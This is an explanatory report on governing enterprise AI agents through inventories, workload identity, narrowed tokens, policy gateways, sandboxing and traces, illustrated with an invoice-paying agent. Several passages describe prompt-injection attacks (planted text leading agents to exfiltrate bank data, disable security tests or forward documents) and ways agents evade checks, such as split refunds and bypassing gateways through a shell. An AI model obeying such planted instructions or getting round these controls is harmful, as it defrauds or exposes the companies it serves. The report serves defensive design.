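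Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes a similar product for applications on Azure and AWS. The product also analyses *attack paths*, the routes an intruder could take from, for example, an exposed interface to a store of sensitive data. These tools are suited to finding mistakes like one Wiz found at Microsoft, where AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data through a misconfigured access token.

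A scan of the invoice agent might find that its interface is open to the internet or that its credentials can read personnel files. It would not find that the agent had renewed a contract, because the renewal changed no setting. Kovrr points out that a correctly configured agent can still do things nobody approved. Kovrr sells a product that covers what these scanners miss, but its point follows from the fact that they check settings rather than actions.

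Kovrr also argues that vendors say too little about the approved state against which they judge a system. A scanner can recognise a public interface as risky, but it can't determine whether an agent was supposed to stay in a pilot or have its work reviewed by a person unless someone has recorded that in a form the scanner can read. Without a good inventory, posture management can find only settings that would be unsafe for almost any system.

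### Comparison with the cloud's tools

The first of the five tests is whether every request goes through the control. Cloud access brokers and cloud posture management both fail it, though cloud posture management can at least list every resource in a known account. AI posture management can do the same for AI in cloud accounts, but neither kind of posture management can detect anything outside those accounts. Refusal comes closest to passing, but only for agents already connected to the checkpoint.

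Most AI discovery tools pass the second test because cloud scans, network logs and bills all come from outside the agent. Telemetry that developers write into an application fails this test. A laptop detector is separate from the agent but runs on the same machine, and Canale and Soulis accept that a determined user with administrator rights can defeat it.

On the third test, fixed rules about settings give repeatable results for AI, as they do for the cloud. Laptop scans are less consistent because the same agent may appear in one scan and not the next.

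Neither generation of tools passes the fourth test, because companies had to choose and set up cloud brokers and cloud posture management, and they have to do the same for most of these AI tools. To use Microsoft's discovery of agents on laptops, for example, a company needs Microsoft's device security and device management products. Refusal records are an exception if a company already has a checkpoint that denies unknown actions.

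The fifth test is whether the customer can check the record. A company can usually confirm that a reported agent exists by inspecting the laptop or account where the tool found it. Checking for omissions is harder because there is no list of all the AI a company uses to compare the record against, whereas a cloud customer can compare a posture scan with the provider's own list of resources.

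## Giving agents an identity and limited authority

When the invoice agent requests a payment, the payment service has to use the request and its credential to determine who is asking and what that principal may do. It does not read the inventory, even if the inventory states exactly what the agent is for. Companies already have good ways to identify a program, but limiting the authority of a program that chooses its own actions is much harder.

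### Whose credentials the agent uses

An agent that works under an employee's login can do whatever the employee can, and nobody can tell the two apart in the logs. An employee who made a bad payment could therefore blame the agent, and the company would have no record to check the claim against. The company also could not revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee.

Clinton's two clear cases are an agent with its own narrow account and an employee at the keyboard. An agent that sorts support tickets or reviews code has its own account, while a personal agent such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork works under the employee's login. Clinton warns that incidents become impossible to explain in the range between the two clear cases, where an agent acts for a person who is not watching.

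According to Clinton, everything Anthropic deploys sits at one end or the other, but that separation is hard to maintain. Cowork increasingly runs in the cloud, where an employee can start a long task and then go into a meeting without watching it. Many companies want agents for this kind of work, because an agent that needs constant supervision saves little time. A credential for delegated work therefore has to identify both the person and the agent, so the agent needs its own identity.

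### Proving which agent is calling

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as a *workload*, meaning a running program, so that companies can identify it by methods that already exist. They wrote their proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Oswal and Cadeddu use the same approach in their product. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

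1. The company starts the agent. The platform it runs on checks properties that the agent cannot choose, such as which program it is, where it is running and under which service account.
2. If these match a rule that the company wrote earlier, the platform issues a credential. The credential links a unique name, such as `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent`, to a secret cryptographic key. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for such names.
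3. The agent connects to the payment service through mutual TLS, a form of encrypted connection in which each side proves that it holds the key matching its credential. The service takes the agent's name from the connection itself.
4. The credential expires within minutes, and the platform repeats its checks before it issues another. To cut off the agent, the company stops the renewals.

Nobody has to register each copy of the agent by hand, so the method suits agents that exist for a single task. It also replaces the fixed API key, which Kasselman and colleagues consider unsuitable for agents. A fixed key typically lasts a long time, works for anyone who copies it and does not show who is using it.

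An agent cannot choose its own name if the checkpoint takes the name from the connection. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that developers can easily lose this protection. If the agent's software writes the caller's name into the request and the checkpoint accepts it, the invoice agent could present itself as the payroll agent. Many gateways also end the encrypted connection and open a new one, which loses the proof of identity. Kasselman and colleagues describe a remedy in which the agent signs each request with its key, so that the proof travels with the message. An attacker might copy a signed message and send it again, so the signature should expire quickly and apply to only one request.

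Workload identity adds overhead, since Oswal and Cadeddu's version needs a helper program beside every agent. A more basic limit is that it identifies the program, not the model's intentions. If the invoice agent follows a planted instruction, it still passes every check because it is the same program running in the same place.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Once the agent can prove its identity, someone has to give it authority. Kasselman and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person allow an application to, for example, read their calendar without giving it their password. The person signs in to an *authorisation server* and approves the request. The server issues an access token, a digital pass that the agent presents to other services. A token can record whom the agent is acting for, which agent it is, which service should accept the token and what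 the token permits.

A token that covers a whole task is more powerful than any one step requires. The agent can therefore exchange it for a narrower token just before each step. Suppose that an accounts clerk starts the invoice agent in the morning:

| | Task token | Token after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for | Accounts clerk | Accounts clerk |
| Agent | Invoice agent | Invoice agent |
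| Accepted by | Authorisation server | Payment service |
| Permits | Processing today's approved invoices | Paying invoice 2207 |
| Expires after | Eight hours | Two minutes |

To pay invoice 2207, the agent sends the task token to the authorisation server, proves its own identity and asks for a token for that payment. The server checks the request against the company's policy and issues the narrower token, which still names both the clerk and the agent. A thief who copied this token could use it for only two minutes, and only to pay that invoice, which the company already intended to pay.

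AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announces a commercial version of this exchange. The new token carries both identities and targets one outside service. Users no longer have to approve each service separately, which saves them time but removes a chance to notice which services the agent is using. The company therefore has to rely more on its policy to control the agent's access.

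The payment service may consist of several smaller programs, and passing the agent's token among them creates another security risk. A thief who finds the token in a log file could reuse it to make a larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the service swap the agent's token for a *transaction token*, which fixes details such as the amount and is useless if anyone changes them.

They also rule out counting a click in the agent's own window as authorisation, though the agent may use that window to ask the clerk to confirm a payment. The authorisation server should obtain the confirmation itself, for example through a notification on the clerk's phone. Otherwise the payment service would have to trust the agent's software to report the clerk's answer correctly.

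### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Kasselman and colleagues would deny the model access to credentials, because a prompt injection could make it reveal them. The harness could still hold them. Clinton goes further, saying the agent's whole environment should never hold "a credential worth stealing". The stricter rule makes sense for an agent that can run code, since that code may be able to read whatever the harness has stored on the same machine.

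When Cowork runs remotely, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated and temporary computing environment. To read a mailbox, it sends a request to a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox. The proxy adds the real credential and forwards the request, so an intruder in the sandbox would not find a mailbox credential to copy. The intruder at Capital One could collect working credentials from the bank's server and use them elsewhere.

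Clinton reports that by July 2026 an internal Anthropic agent wrote more than half of the code that the company's staff and agents submitted for review. Clinton says this is safe mainly because the agent works on temporary machines that are separate from production keys, and because people review every change. Because Anthropic uses both controls, its experience does not show how well either would work alone.

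A proxy prevents credentials from being stolen but not from being misused. If a planted instruction leads the invoice agent to request a payment, the proxy still adds the credential. The proxy is also a valuable target because it can use the credentials of every agent it serves. The separation between agent and credentials is even weaker on an employee's own computer. Clinton notes that an agent there could delete a production system through an engineer's browser or command line.

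### Authority that passes through several agents

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, which may call a third. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that policy engines, the software that decides from written rules whether to allow a requested action, typically check only the most recent caller and not who delegated the work. A powerful agent can then do something for a requester who has no right to do it, which security specialists call the *confused deputy* problem. This is how the patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's example came to delete firewall logs for someone who could not have deleted them directly.

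Tallam's alternative is a *composite principal*, which treats the whole chain of delegation as the party making the request. Each member has a set of capabilities, meaning permissions to take particular actions on particular resources. If the sets are *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>n</sub>, the chain's effective authority at time *t* is

*A*(*t*) = {*c* ∈ *C*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *C*<sub>n</sub> : *c* has not expired at *t*}

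In words, the last agent may do only what every member of the chain may do, and only while the permission lasts. Suppose that the head of accounts payable delegates to the invoice agent, which delegates to a payment agent that also works for the payroll department:

- *C*<sub>1</sub>, head of accounts payable = {read invoices, look up orders, pay approved invoices, change bank details, sign contracts}
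- *C*<sub>2</sub>, invoice agent = {read invoices, look up orders, pay approved invoices}
- *C*<sub>3</sub>, payment agent = {look up orders, pay approved invoices, pay salaries}

The intersection contains two permissions: looking up orders and paying approved invoices. If the permission to look up orders expires at 10:00, only the permission to pay approved invoices remains.

Suppose an attacker takes over the payment agent at 10:05. Through this chain, the attacker cannot pay salaries, because neither the manager nor the invoice agent is allowed to. The attacker also cannot change a supplier's bank details or sign a contract. But the attacker can still pay any approved invoice, including one that the company is holding back during a dispute. If the payment service does not check for duplicates, the attacker can pay the same invoice twice.

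The limit also applies to each chain separately. If the payroll department has delegated work to the same payment agent that morning, the attacker can pay salaries through the payroll chain. Giving each department its own payment agent would reduce this risk, but there would be more agents to manage.

The result also depends on how precisely the company defines capabilities. If the payment service has only one capability, "make payments", then all three sets contain it and the intersection permits the subscription renewal, because the service does not distinguish renewals from other payments.

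Tallam built the decision software and reports that the intersection rule held in every trial. Each decision took a few millionths of a second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The trials did not involve a live agent, and Tallam argues for the design's properties without formally proving them. Adoption may be a bigger obstacle than speed, because each service would need to receive and interpret the whole chain. AWS's exchanged token identifies one user and one agent, which is enough for only the simplest chain.

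### The Instagram takeovers

*Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that Meta announced an AI support assistant in March 2026 for people with account problems on Facebook and Instagram. Attackers soon found that it would help them get into other people's Instagram accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) reports that the chatbot sent a message to the attackers' own email address when they asked it to.

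Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the fault. Locked-out users could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that did not match the account, but because of a bug it sent the link anyway. An attacker could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

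Meta reported that the breach affected 20,225 people, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). According to the filing, the breach occurred on 17 April and was discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. Meta describes its count for Nebraska as an upper bound because some owners may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts. The total is probably an upper bound for the same reason. The accounts reportedly taken over included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora (SecurityWeek).

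Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. This is partly fair, since an ordinary web form with the same bug would have exposed the same accounts, and nothing in Meta's explanation suggests that anyone tampered with the model. Giving the chatbot a better identity would not have helped, because it was already clear which program was making the request.

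The weakness was the chatbot's authority. Once Meta's check failed, the chatbot could get a reset link for someone else's account sent to an address that a stranger supplied. The intersection rule would have forbidden this, because a stranger who hasn't proved any connection to an account should at most be able to have a link sent to the address on file. But a company has to enforce the rule with a check, and that check could fail as Meta's did.

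Meta could have made the chatbot safer by letting it request a reset link for an account but not supply an address, so that the link could go only to the address on file. Legitimate users would have lost nothing, since Meta meant to reject unfamiliar addresses anyway. Clinton similarly advises removing a dangerous action from an agent's tools instead of trusting the agent not to use it. An administrator might, for example, let an agent draft documents but never send them.

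### What companies can use now

The large cloud companies now sell identity systems made for agents. HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026) dates the general release of Microsoft's product, Entra Agent ID, to 1 May 2026. Administrators write a blueprint that sets credentials and policies, and then create individual agent identities from it. A company can also name a human sponsor for each agent, and the product automatically transfers that role when the sponsor changes jobs or leaves, a common reason agents lose their owners. The product can also cover agents that run on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

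In November, Microsoft (2026) extended temporary privileged access to agents in a preview version, so an agent can receive a powerful permission when a task needs it instead of holding it permanently. Microsoft (2026) also reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, a related management product. This figure does not measure how many of those agents have suitably narrow permissions.

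Google Cloud assigns each agent on its platform a SPIFFE name and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. That is far longer than the few minutes Oswal and Cadeddu allow, but Google also ties access tokens to the certificate, so a thief could not use a stolen token elsewhere. Agents do not share identities by default, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for them, though they can for service accounts (Google Cloud). Administrators can also limit which resources an agent may reach, whatever other permissions it has. Agent Identity became generally available in July 2026 (Mitchell, *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*, 2026), and a set of access policies for the platform followed on 31 August (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026).

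AWS gives each agent its own identity in a central directory. In an example from its security blog, a web application passes a user's request to an agent. AWS checks the user's token and issues another that binds the user to the agent. The agent then reads the company's database with credentials limited to that user's data. When the agent needs information from an outside service, AWS performs a token exchange.

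These products would be more useful if a token from one company worked with another company's services. Kasselman and five colleagues are trying to make that possible without a new protocol. They work at AWS, OpenAI, the identity companies Okta and Ping Identity, and the security companies Zscaler and Defakto Security, so their draft has support from firms that would have to implement it. By September 2026, an IETF working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved a standard.

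*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the draft for platforms that host many agents for each customer. A service would decide once whether to trust the platform's signing system for a given customer and, if so, would accept the tokens that system signs for the customer's individual agents. Carleton works at Anthropic, which runs such a platform. In NIST's 2026 draft on agent identity, Booth and colleagues are more tentative, asking industry how to apply existing identity standards and least privilege to agents.

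### Comparison with cloud IAM

Every API call to AWS goes through IAM, so IAM passes the first test. Agent identity covers only services that accept the new credentials. Kasselman and colleagues expect agents to need separate credentials for some older systems. An agent that uses an employee's login bypasses the new controls.

Workload identity passes the second test because the platform issues the credential based on facts the agent does not control. A proxy outside the sandbox also passes. An agent on a laptop often fails because it can use whatever its user has already signed in to.

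Products differ on the fourth test, whether the control is on by default. Google assigns an identity when a customer deploys an agent on its platform, and binds tokens by default. Microsoft publishes instructions for moving older agents to Agent ID, so those agents stay outside it until someone moves them. With AWS's token exchange, developers have to build the narrower tokens into their agents.

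The fifth test is whether customers can check the record. Kasselman and colleagues would require a tamper-evident log that records, for each decision, the agent, the person it acted for and the action it requested. Products do not always provide such a log. In July 2026, customers could collect a stream of Cowork's actions, but Anthropic did not include those actions in its formal audit logs.

Agents differ most from ordinary cloud programs on the third test, which requires the same decision for the same input. Checking a token and calculating an intersection are repeatable, but deciding what authority a task needs is not, because an agent receives its task in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the task into permissions before the agent asks for them, but their draft does not cover how to do this.

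If a model translates a task into permissions, it may request different permissions for the same task on different days, and a planted instruction may influence what it requests. If a person does it, they must either consider every step or grant broad permissions in advance, as Capital One did for its firewall. The invoice agent could therefore request and receive a token to pay the document-signing company for a contract that nobody asked the agent to renew, even though the token names the right clerk and agent, works only at the payment service and expires in two minutes.

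## Checking an agent's actions before they take effect

An agent with a narrow token can still pay for the wrong thing. The company has one more chance to stop the payment, after the agent's model chooses it and before the payment service carries it out. A *gateway*, a checkpoint through which requests to models or tools must pass, can hold the request while a policy engine compares it with the company's written rules.

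### One payment through a gateway

Oswal and Cadeddu trace an agent's email through their product step by step, and a payment would take the same route. The invoice agent's model picks the payment tool and fills in the details. Before the tool runs, the agent's software sends the gateway a request such as this one:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent | Encrypted connection |
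| Acting for | Accounts clerk | Signed token |
| Action | Pay invoice | Model |
| Invoice | 2207 | Model |
| Amount | $1,840 | Model |
| Recipient's account | Ends in 4471 | Model |

A planted instruction could have changed anything that came from the model, so the gateway can take only the first two rows on trust. It first confirms that nobody has switched the agent off. Oswal and Cadeddu repeat this check at every request, so an administrator can stop an agent at its next action without waiting for its credential to expire. The policy engine then applies the rule for payments, which might read:

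```
permit "pay invoice" if
    agent is the invoice agent
    and the clerk works in accounts payable
    and the invoice is approved and unpaid
    and amount = amount on the invoice
    and account = account on file for the supplier
    and amount <= $5,000
otherwise deny
```

If every condition holds, the gateway returns "permit" and the payment goes ahead.

The first two conditions establish who is making the request. Alone, they would let the agent pay any amount to anyone. The rule also checks that the account number in the request matches the supplier's record. Suppose a fraudulent email tells the agent that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent requests a payment to the new account. The rule blocks the payment because the numbers don't match. The gateway has to fetch the record itself, because a copy supplied by the agent could contain the false number too.

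The same rule stops the subscription renewal, because there is no approved invoice for a contract that nobody has agreed to. Requiring every payment to name an approved invoice lets software check what each payment is for. This works only as long as the agent cannot approve invoices itself.

These details, including bank details, must be sent to the gateway to be checked. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that refusing unknown actions by default does not limit this disclosure. If an administrator makes one more field visible to the policy engine, no request fails, so nobody gets a warning.

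Their gateway also returns its decision to the agent, which then proceeds or stops. An intruder who controlled the agent's software could ignore a refusal unless the payment service rejected every payment the gateway had not approved.

Large vendors now offer rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that administrators can limit an action's parameters across a workspace, and that an agent's builder can add limits for that agent alone. Microsoft (2026) publishes an open-source toolkit that applies fixed rules to agents' actions.

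### Permitted steps that do harm together

An employee might ask an agent to summarise a confidential quarterly report and send a message about it. The agent has permission to read the report and send email. If it sends the message to an outside address, because of a planted instruction or a simple mistake, the two permitted actions together leak the report. A rule applied to each request separately would allow both.

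Tallam, who gives this example, argues that existing policy engines such as Amazon's Cedar and the open-source Open Policy Agent fall short for five reasons:

1. They judge one request at a time, so they cannot assess a plan before its first step runs.
2. They treat the requester as a single principal and lose the chain of delegation behind it.
3. They state permissions in absolute terms, with no built-in way to give one agent another's permissions minus a few.
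4. They keep no history of the session, so reading the report has no effect on the later email.
5. They can only allow or deny.

The report can leak because the check has no record of the agent's earlier actions. Tallam proposes removing the agent's permission to send anything outside the company as soon as it reads confidential material, so that the email is blocked like any other forbidden action. But this rule would also stop an agent from sending the report to the company's auditors at an employee's request. The rule also covers only one session, so an agent might get past it by saving its summary and emailing it the next day.

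Tallam somewhat overstates how far existing policy engines fall short, since most of what agents need is new software around those engines. A gateway could keep the history and pass it to Cedar as one more fact about the request. Tallam says this would harm correctness and speed but reports no test of it, and elsewhere suggests that companies wrap an existing policy language in software that keeps the history. Oswal and Cadeddu already use Cedar in their product.

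Judging a whole plan is harder than judging a single tool call. Tallam identifies seven points at which a control could intervene, from when the agent forms a plan to when the result is recorded, and considers the first the most valuable. But few agent frameworks let outside software inspect a plan, while all of them expose the tool call, so most companies can start only by checking single calls.

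Even a rule that takes an agent's earlier actions into account can fail if it restricts a particular tool rather than an effect. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company. The agent could still add an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar would send that person the details. Tallam would require approval for any action that sends information outside, whichever tool the agent uses. Someone then has to label every tool with its effects and keep the labels correct when vendors update the tools.

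Refunds pose a similar problem, because an agent could split one large refund into several credits that each fall below the approval threshold. Tallam would require approval for every action that gives a customer money. That would catch split refunds, but a person would have to review even trivial credits. Checking each customer's running total against the threshold would also catch them, with fewer approval requests.

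### Outcomes beyond allow and deny

A flat refusal can end a legitimate task over a small fault. Tallam proposes six other outcomes, illustrated here with the invoice agent:

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The action waits while a check finishes | The gateway rechecks the clerk's authority before a large payment |
| Escalate | A person or a more senior system decides | A manager considers the subscription renewal |
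| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | The agent loses outside email after it reads bank details |
| Modify | The gateway changes the request before it runs | A reference code replaces a full account number |
| Defer | The action waits for an event, up to a deadline | The payment waits until the warehouse confirms delivery |
| Roll back | The system undoes earlier steps | The accounts system reverses a wrong ledger entry |

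Pause and defer overlap, since both wait for a condition and can have a time limit. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a shorter list of responses: allow, deny, modify, defer and require stronger authorisation. It reserves "defer" for cases where there isn't enough information to tell whether an action is safe. For example, an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance period may be doing its job or following an attacker's instructions, and it is better to wait for more information than to guess.

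Rolling back is the least dependable of the six. A company can't unsend an email, and if it pays the wrong supplier, it can only ask for the money back. Other agents may also have acted on the change before anyone reversed it. Tallam acknowledges these limits and recommends that companies classify actions in advance by whether they can undo them, and require explicit permission for those they can't. In the banking example, a person reviews every transfer before it runs. Rolling back works better for software releases, because deployment systems can often restore the previous version.

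Errico also wants the check to consider what the user asked for. Some actions, such as deleting a production database, would always fail the check. Deleting a few records looks dangerous too, but it is correct if the user wrote "clean up my test data". Software that makes this judgement has to interpret ordinary language, probably with a second model, and planted text could mislead that model as well. OpenAI would let a reviewing model flag unclear cases and recommend escalation, but would never rely on it alone to block actions that must not happen automatically.

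### Limits that do not depend on spotting an attack

A company can also restrict what is within the agent's reach, whatever the agent tries to do. Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden text telling the invoice agent to collect every supplier's bank details, post them to a web address and delete the originals. The model obeys, and no filter recognises the text as an attack. Four limits could still reduce the damage:

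- A list of permitted connectors, the links between an agent and outside services, determines which systems the agent can use. In Anthropic's Cowork, an administrator has to enable each connector and each user then has to authorise their own account. If the supplier database is not on the list, the agent cannot collect the details from it.
- Administrators can remove single verbs from a connector. An agent without "delete" can still read and search, but it cannot destroy the originals.
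- Isolated execution keeps the agent's programs in a sandbox, so commands that it runs cannot reach files or programs on other machines.
- A list of permitted network destinations blocks the upload, because the attacker's address is not on it.

These limits block the effect an attacker wants without having to distinguish planted instructions from genuine ones, so making an attack more persuasive doesn't help. Attackers can still misuse the actions that are permitted. For example, an agent allowed to pay invoices can still pay the wrong one at an attacker's request.

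Clinton calls the network list the strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic from a remote Cowork session passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, so Clinton argues that an attacker has nowhere to send stolen data. This argument holds if the company controls every destination on the list, but many useful destinations are shared services. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design that lets research agents reach GitHub and operations agents reach the messaging service Telegram. Attackers can open accounts on both, so for services like these, a control also has to check which account or recipient the data is going to.

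OpenAI warns that a command shell combined with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls, and advises companies to test tools in combination as well as alone. In its example, a coding agent reads planted text in a repository telling it to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes, and the agent can propose code but not merge it, so the agent may waste time but the harmful change does not reach production.

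### Nine agents in healthcare

Maiti's four-layer design comes from a healthcare technology company that runs nine agents on the open-source OpenClaw framework. Software called gVisor isolates each agent by intercepting its programs' requests to the operating system. A separate proxy holds the credentials. Each type of agent has its own list of network destinations. The prompt includes instructions about which content the model should distrust. Maiti considers the prompt layer the weakest because it works only if the model follows the instructions.

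In an audit on 11 March 2026, an auditing agent found 12 API keys in one agent's shell settings, an AWS key in another's, and, on two machines, credential files that other users could read. It fixed these four high-severity faults the same day, but several medium-severity ones stayed open. Six of the nine machines had nothing worse than low-severity faults. The auditing agent could log in to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target in the fleet.

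Maiti presents the four layers as deployed, but the paper's account of the machines lists the full design as the target of a migration. At the time of the audit, the newest machines recorded outgoing traffic and filtered lookups of internet addresses, but did not yet have gVisor, the credential proxy or a network list for each agent. Maiti also describes a 90-day deployment, but the three versions of the machines span only about five weeks, from 3 February to 9 March.

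Maiti also compares the design with 11 case studies, most of them failures, from an earlier study of OpenClaw agents, and concludes that it would directly address nine. Maiti reached this conclusion by reasoning and did not repeat the attacks. The case shows that a company handling medical data had left agents' credentials exposed and that simple scanning found them, but it does not show how well the four layers would stop an attacker.

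Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is trivial compared with the half-second to three seconds a model takes to respond. File reads become 20% to 40% slower. The network lists need continual upkeep because large services change their IP addresses and developers sometimes need temporary access to a new destination.

### Where a person should decide

OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers. If a person did every check, the agent would save little time. In accounts payable, PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* suggests that an agent could check an invoice, confirm its approvals and put it in the right payment batch. People would handle the exceptions, such as a supplier that suddenly changes its bank account, an unusually large invoice or a recipient the company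 has never paid before.

Whoever approves an action needs to see its effect. OpenAI advises showing what the agent proposes to do, what it will change and where anything will go, not just the name of a familiar service. For the subscription renewal, the manager would learn almost nothing from "Allow the invoice agent to use the payment service?" A better request would be "Pay $1,200 to renew the document-signing contract for 12 months. No approved invoice exists."

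The description in an approval prompt must also match the action. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or showed the user one action while another ran. A gateway can reduce this risk by writing the description from the request it is about to forward, instead of using the agent's summary.

Reviewers may still approve requests without reading them. Errico says that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute and that overloaded reviewers start approving requests automatically. At 200 calls a minute, escalating only 1% would send a reviewer 120 requests an hour. Tallam shares the concern and proposes keeping the share of escalated actions within a target range, since too few escalations are also a bad sign. Neither measures how often people approve without reading. A high approval rate would not prove that they do, because most requests may deserve approval. A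 company could check by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that reviewers should reject.

OpenAI's workspace agents require human approval by default for any action that writes to another system, but the person who builds an agent can change that setting. A builder who receives complaints about constant approval prompts has a reason to change it.

### What the checks cost

Checking an agent's action against the rules takes far less time than the action itself. Tallam's policy software, tested on its own, averaged at most about 15 microseconds per decision, even with 32 rule clauses and a chain of 16 principals. An agent's action usually takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds.

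A working gateway adds slower steps, because the request has to cross the network and the gateway has to save its decision to permanent storage before the agent can act. Oswal and Cadeddu describe both delays without giving timings. Their gateway also signs the records in sequence, so if each request waits for its signature, requests queue behind one another. Signing shortly after the decision is faster, but someone could alter the record without detection in the brief interval before it is signed.

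Outages are a more serious drawback. When Oswal and Cadeddu's gateway is unreachable, every agent that depends on it has to stop. They accept this because a gateway that let every action through when it failed would offer no protection just when something had gone wrong. For the invoice agent, an hour's outage means late payments. For an agent that helps engineers respond to incidents, the fault that took down the gateway might be the one they need help with. The gateway therefore has to be as reliable as the most important agent that depends on it.

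Putting an agent behind a gateway also takes engineering time. Oswal and Cadeddu compared two equivalent agents and found that the one behind the gateway needed several times as much code. Most of that code is reusable, so connecting the tenth agent takes far less work than connecting the first.

Neither Tallam nor Oswal and Cadeddu have tested a complete system against attacks, so nobody can yet weigh these drawbacks against a measured benefit. Tallam replayed a few attacks, including the leaked report, and the software responded as intended, but the agent and the systems around it were simulated. Tallam proposes a fuller test with AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests in settings such as email and banking. Such a test should count legitimate tasks that fail as well as attacks that succeed.

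The closest available figure is for CaMeL, a related defence that tracks where data comes from and restricts where it may go. According to Tallam, agents completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. That is a modest reduction for blocking a whole class of data theft, though a company's own rules could easily be more or less restrictive.

### When checks inside the application are enough

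Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an agent with a small, fixed set of actions may not need a gateway, and the case for simple checks is stronger than they suggest. Suppose an agent can only read an invoice mailbox and draft replies for a clerk. A planted instruction may mislead its model, but the model cannot rewrite the program that limits it to those two tools. This check becomes vulnerable if the agent can run code or edit its own settings.

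A company can also put the most important limits in the service that the agent uses. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment service would enforce the payment threshold. That limit applies to every caller, including agents the company doesn't know about, and it works even if a gateway goes offline. A gateway is more useful when a rule depends on what an agent did in more than one service, as with the confidential report and the email.

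### Comparison with cloud permission checks

Unlike IAM, a gateway covers only the requests sent through it. An agent with a command shell and open network access could bypass it by contacting the payment service directly. A company can prevent this by making the gateway the only destination the agent can reach. Passing the first test therefore depends on the network limits as much as on the gateway.

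A gateway passes the second test because it runs outside the agent. Defaults vary by product. Oswal and Cadeddu's gateway refuses any action that no rule permits, as IAM does, and Cowork's connectors stay off until an administrator enables them. OpenAI's product requires approval by default, but its limits on parameters apply only after someone writes them. To pass the fifth test, a gateway needs a separate record of its decisions that customers can check, much as IAM relies on CloudTrail.

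Written rules can pass the third test. Tallam's software gives the same decision whenever the request, principals, policy and session history are the same. But the history makes those decisions harder to test in advance, because an email that passes in one session may fail in another if the agent has first read a different file. AWS could check its new version of IAM by running it beside the old one on live requests, but a company that changed a rule that depends on session history would have to replay whole sequences of actions. After a refusal, a live agent might also take different steps from those in the recording.

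## Recording what an AI system did

When the gateway permits a payment that turns out to be wrong, the company has to work out what happened from its records. The gateway's entry might show only that the invoice agent requested a payment of $1,840 and that the rules allowed it. It wouldn't show which email the agent had read, which version of the model generated the request, or whether the money left the account. Those facts are recorded in other systems, so investigators need a way to link the records.

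### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry, the records that software emits about its own operation, comes in three main kinds. A log lists individual events, such as a tool call at 10:02. A metric is a measurement over time, such as the number of payments per hour. A trace is the linked record of one task from start to finish, and a span is the record of a single step in it. Each span identifies the larger step it belongs to, so the spans of a task form a tree. *TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) treats this tree as the main structure for governing agents.

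Microsoft gives an example of why metrics alone are inadequate. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the text back, and the email agent then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Nothing crashes and no request fails, so the system's health metrics all look normal. A log of sent mail would show that the documents left, but investigators would need a trace to connect the email with the web page. Microsoft therefore recommends recording what text went into each model call, where each piece came from and how far the company trusts that source.

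Metrics are still useful. A sudden rise in the number of tokens an agent uses (the units of text that providers usually charge for) can be a sign that someone is misusing the agent or that a model update has changed its behaviour.

### The trace of one invoice

At 10:02 an accounts clerk asks the invoice agent to process the day's invoices, and the agent pays invoice 2207. A real trace would contain many model calls, but a simplified one needs only six spans:

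| Span | Part of | What happened | Fields an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User request | – | The clerk starts the task | Clerk, agent name and version, task identifier |
| 2. Retrieval | 1 | The harness fetches the invoice and purchase order | Source searched, document identifiers, origin of each document |
| 3. Model call | 1 | The model reads them and asks for the payment tool | Provider, model requested, model that answered, tokens used |
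| 4. Tool call | 1 | The harness runs `pay_invoice` | Tool name and description, call identifier, arguments |
| 5. Policy decision | 4 | The gateway permits the payment | Decision, version of the rule, permissions in force, any approver |
| 6. Effect | 4 | The payment service sends $1,840 | Payment reference, amount, recipient, final status |

Every span also needs a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the trace.

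The record of a model call has one field for the model name the company requested and another for the version that answered, which may be more specific. If the agent's behaviour changes, the second field can show that the provider had just switched versions.

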